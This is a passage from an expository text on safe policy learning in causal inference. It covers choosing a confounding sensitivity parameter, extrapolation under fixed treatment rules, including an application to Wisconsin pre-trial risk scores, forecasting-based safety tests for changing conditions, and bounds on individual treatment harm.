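The data can't determine Γ, so the analyst has to choose it. One way is to leave out each recorded feature in turn and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, leaving out most features other than age changed the odds by a factor between about 0.8 and 1.2. An analyst who believes that no hidden factor matters more than these features would choose a Γ of about 1.2. But a hidden factor can easily matter more than the recorded ones. If the ward's files contained only hair colour and day of admission, this check would give a Γ close to 1 even if a hidden factor strongly influenced treatment.

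### When a fixed rule made every decision

The opposite problem arises when a hospital always follows a written rule, such as giving a drug to every patient with a severity score of 3 or more and to nobody else. The score explains every decision, so there is no hidden confounding. But there is also no overlap, because the files contain no treated patients with a score of 2. Calculating the importance weight for treating a patient with that score would require dividing by zero.

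Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, approach this in three steps:

1. **Work out what the data determine.** For every kind of patient, the records give the average outcome under the baseline's action. They therefore determine the baseline's value, and also the new policy's results wherever it takes the same action.
2. **Restrict the rest.** The analyst assumes that the unknown average outcomes belong to some class of functions. For example, they may change by at most a fixed amount between neighbouring scores.
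3. **Assume the worst.** Among all the functions in the class that fit the known outcomes, the method uses the least favourable one to value each policy, then picks the policy with the highest value.

In the invented example below, survival with the drug can change by at most 3 percentage points from one score to the next. It is known to be 85%, 82% and 79% at scores of 3, 4 and 5.

| Score | Baseline | Known survival | Lowest possible survival with the drug | New policy |
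|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No drug | 90% | 76% | No drug |
| 1 | No drug | 84% | 79% | No drug |
| 2 | No drug | 78% | 82% | Drug |

Patients with a score of 2 should get the drug, because even in the worst case their survival rate would be 4 points higher than it is now. If survival could change by 8 points per step, the lowest possible rate at a score of 2 would be 77%, and the hospital would keep its current rule. The hospital can't tell from its records which limit is right.

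The hospital can again fall back on its baseline, so the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline if the assumed class contains the truth. With limited data, the known outcomes are estimates, so the method uses a confidence band around them. This caution means the hospital may miss good changes. In one of Ben-Michael and colleagues' examples, the best policy would treat everyone and improve the average outcome by 4.2%. The cautious policy extended treatment to only some of the untreated groups and improved the average outcome by 2.5%.

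Another possible assumption is that the effects of risk factors add up. Suppose a hospital's rule is to treat only patients who have both of two risk factors. Untreated survival is 90% with neither factor, 80% with only the first and 75% with only the second. The factors lower survival by 10 and 15 points, so under this assumption untreated survival with both would be 65%. If 60% of treated patients with both factors survive, the hospital should stop treating them. It still can't learn whether to treat anyone else, because it has never treated a patient with only one factor or none.

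#### Pre-trial risk scores in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether to release arrested people before trial. One part adds up points for factors such as age and past convictions, and flags anyone with 4 or more points as being at higher risk of committing a new violent crime.

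The data come from an experiment with 1,891 cases, in which a judge saw the scores for a random 948. The scoring rule never varied, so people with the same features were either all flagged or all unflagged, leaving no overlap between the two groups. The control group still let the researchers make assumptions about the effect of showing the judge a score, which they consider weaker than assumptions about crime rates.

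Their first analysis changed only the number of points needed for a flag. They assigned a harm of 1 to a flag, to represent a possible detention, and varied the harm assigned to a violent crime.

| Cost of a violent crime, compared with a flag | Recommended threshold |
|---|---|
| Between 1 and 11 times | 6 points |
| 11 times or more | 4 points, as now |

Raising the threshold to 6 would remove 95% of the flags. The method recommends fewer flags because it counts each one against a policy, and the possible increase in crime is too small to outweigh the reduction in flags. The data did not show that flags were useless. The switch at 11 implies that, in the worst case, removing 11 flags would lead to about one more violent crime. The confidence level was 80%, lower than the 95% in most of the tests described earlier.

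A second analysis kept the threshold at 4 but let the points for each factor change. Past violent convictions received less weight when a violent crime was counted as only slightly more harmful than a flag, and the original points stayed the same when it was counted as at least five times as harmful.

The researchers then put the cost on the judge's decision to require cash bail instead of on the flag. This seems more sensible, since a flag does little harm unless it changes the judge's decision. With this cost, they found no change that was safe at any confidence level above zero. They also examined the table that turns the other risk scores into a bail recommendation. Once they allowed for statistical uncertainty, the method generally kept the existing table, except when they treated a violent crime as no worse than a bail recommendation, which few people would accept.

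The form of the old rule affects what we can learn from data collected under it. No single factor always triggers the violence flag, so the data contain flagged and unflagged people with each factor. If the factors' effects are additive, that is enough to estimate them. In the bail table, a high score on either of two scales always leads to a recommendation of cash bail, so the data can't show what would happen if people with such a score got a more lenient recommendation.

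A rule with a cutoff on a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure, offers more information. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical but get different treatments, so comparing them gives the treatment's effect at the cutoff. Economists call this a regression-discontinuity design. Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai adapted safe policy learning to such designs in 2022, and Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai later developed a Bayesian version. Jin and Egami list both among the methods that protect the average outcome.

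### When conditions change

Old records can mislead even when the past decisions were randomised. Suppose survival under the baseline has stayed at 70% for five years. Under a new policy, survival would have been 80% in the first year, then fallen by 2 points a year as a new strain of the infection spread. The new policy averages 76% over the five years, so with enough records it passes an ordinary test against the baseline. If the trend continues, survival under the new policy will be 68% by the seventh year.

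Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, test a policy's forecast performance instead of its past average. An episode is one complete run of decisions, such as one patient's treatment. Their method, SPIN, keeps HCPI's separate records for searching and testing, and repeats these steps:

1. Use importance weights to estimate how well a policy would have done in each past episode.
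2. Fit a trend to these estimates and extend it to a future episode.
3. Search for the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its forecast.
4. On the test records, switch only if the new policy's lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound.
5. Collect more data with whichever policy is now in use.

The baseline needs a forecast too, because its future performance is unknown. A form of bootstrap provides the confidence intervals. Each of the two bounds can fail with probability α/2, so the chance of switching to a worse policy is at most α. An ordinary safety test is the special case where the trend is flat.

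Chandak and colleagues assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, made up of a fixed set of curves, plus independent noise. They show that assuming a slowly changing environment instead would only loosely limit how much performance can change. Suppose γ = 0.95, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the probabilities of the next state change by a total of at most 0.01 from one episode to the next. A policy's expected return could still change by 3.8 per episode, when returns can only lie between −20 and 20.

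The assumption rules out sudden breaks, such as a new test that changes which patients a hospital admits. It also requires that past decisions don't cause the change. If the new strain spread because of the ward's own antibiotic prescriptions, SPIN's guarantee wouldn't apply. An analyst can check how well a trend fits the past, but not whether it will continue. Like other importance-weighting methods, SPIN also needs overlap and gives noisy estimates over long series of decisions.

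### What this means for individual harm

The repairs by Kallus and Zhou, Ben-Michael and colleagues, and Chandak and colleagues all protect the average outcome. Methods that limit individual harm must also handle the unknown coupling, and they usually assume no hidden confounding. Li and colleagues and Jin and Egami make this assumption, as does *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025), which bounds the harm rate by dividing patients into groups.

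*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) tests its rules under "unmeasured confounding", but the term there refers to a hidden factor that links a person's two potential outcomes. In those simulations, treatment depends only on recorded features.

Hidden confounding can make a harmless drug look as though it must harm people. In the frailty example, recorded survival is 72% without the drug and 58% with it, so the usual lower limit on the harm rate is 14%. But the drug improves survival in both groups and may harm nobody.

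We can correct this by combining the ranges that Γ allows with the usual limits on the harm rate. With Γ = 2, survival is between 56% and 84% without the drug and between 41% and 73% with it.

| Assumption | Harm at least | Harm at most |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounding | 14% | 42% |
| Γ = 2 | 0 | 59% |

The upper limit of 59% is the highest possible death rate with the drug. Apart from sampling error, these limits hold if Γ is large enough, but they may be wider than necessary. A hospital that capped worst-case harm would then be able to treat fewer people.

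The same reasoning works for a fixed rule. In the severity example, the new policy gives the drug to patients with a score of 2, at least 82% of whom survive with it. At most 18% can die on the drug, so the change can harm at most 18% of these patients while raising their average survival by at least 4 points. Both bounds depend on the same smoothness assumption.

Jin and Egami's guarantee also relies on new patients coming from the same population as past ones, so it may not hold if things change over time. They say they can extend the method to cases where the mix of recorded features changes. That would help a ward that now admits more patients over 80, but not one where the drug has become less effective for patients of that age.
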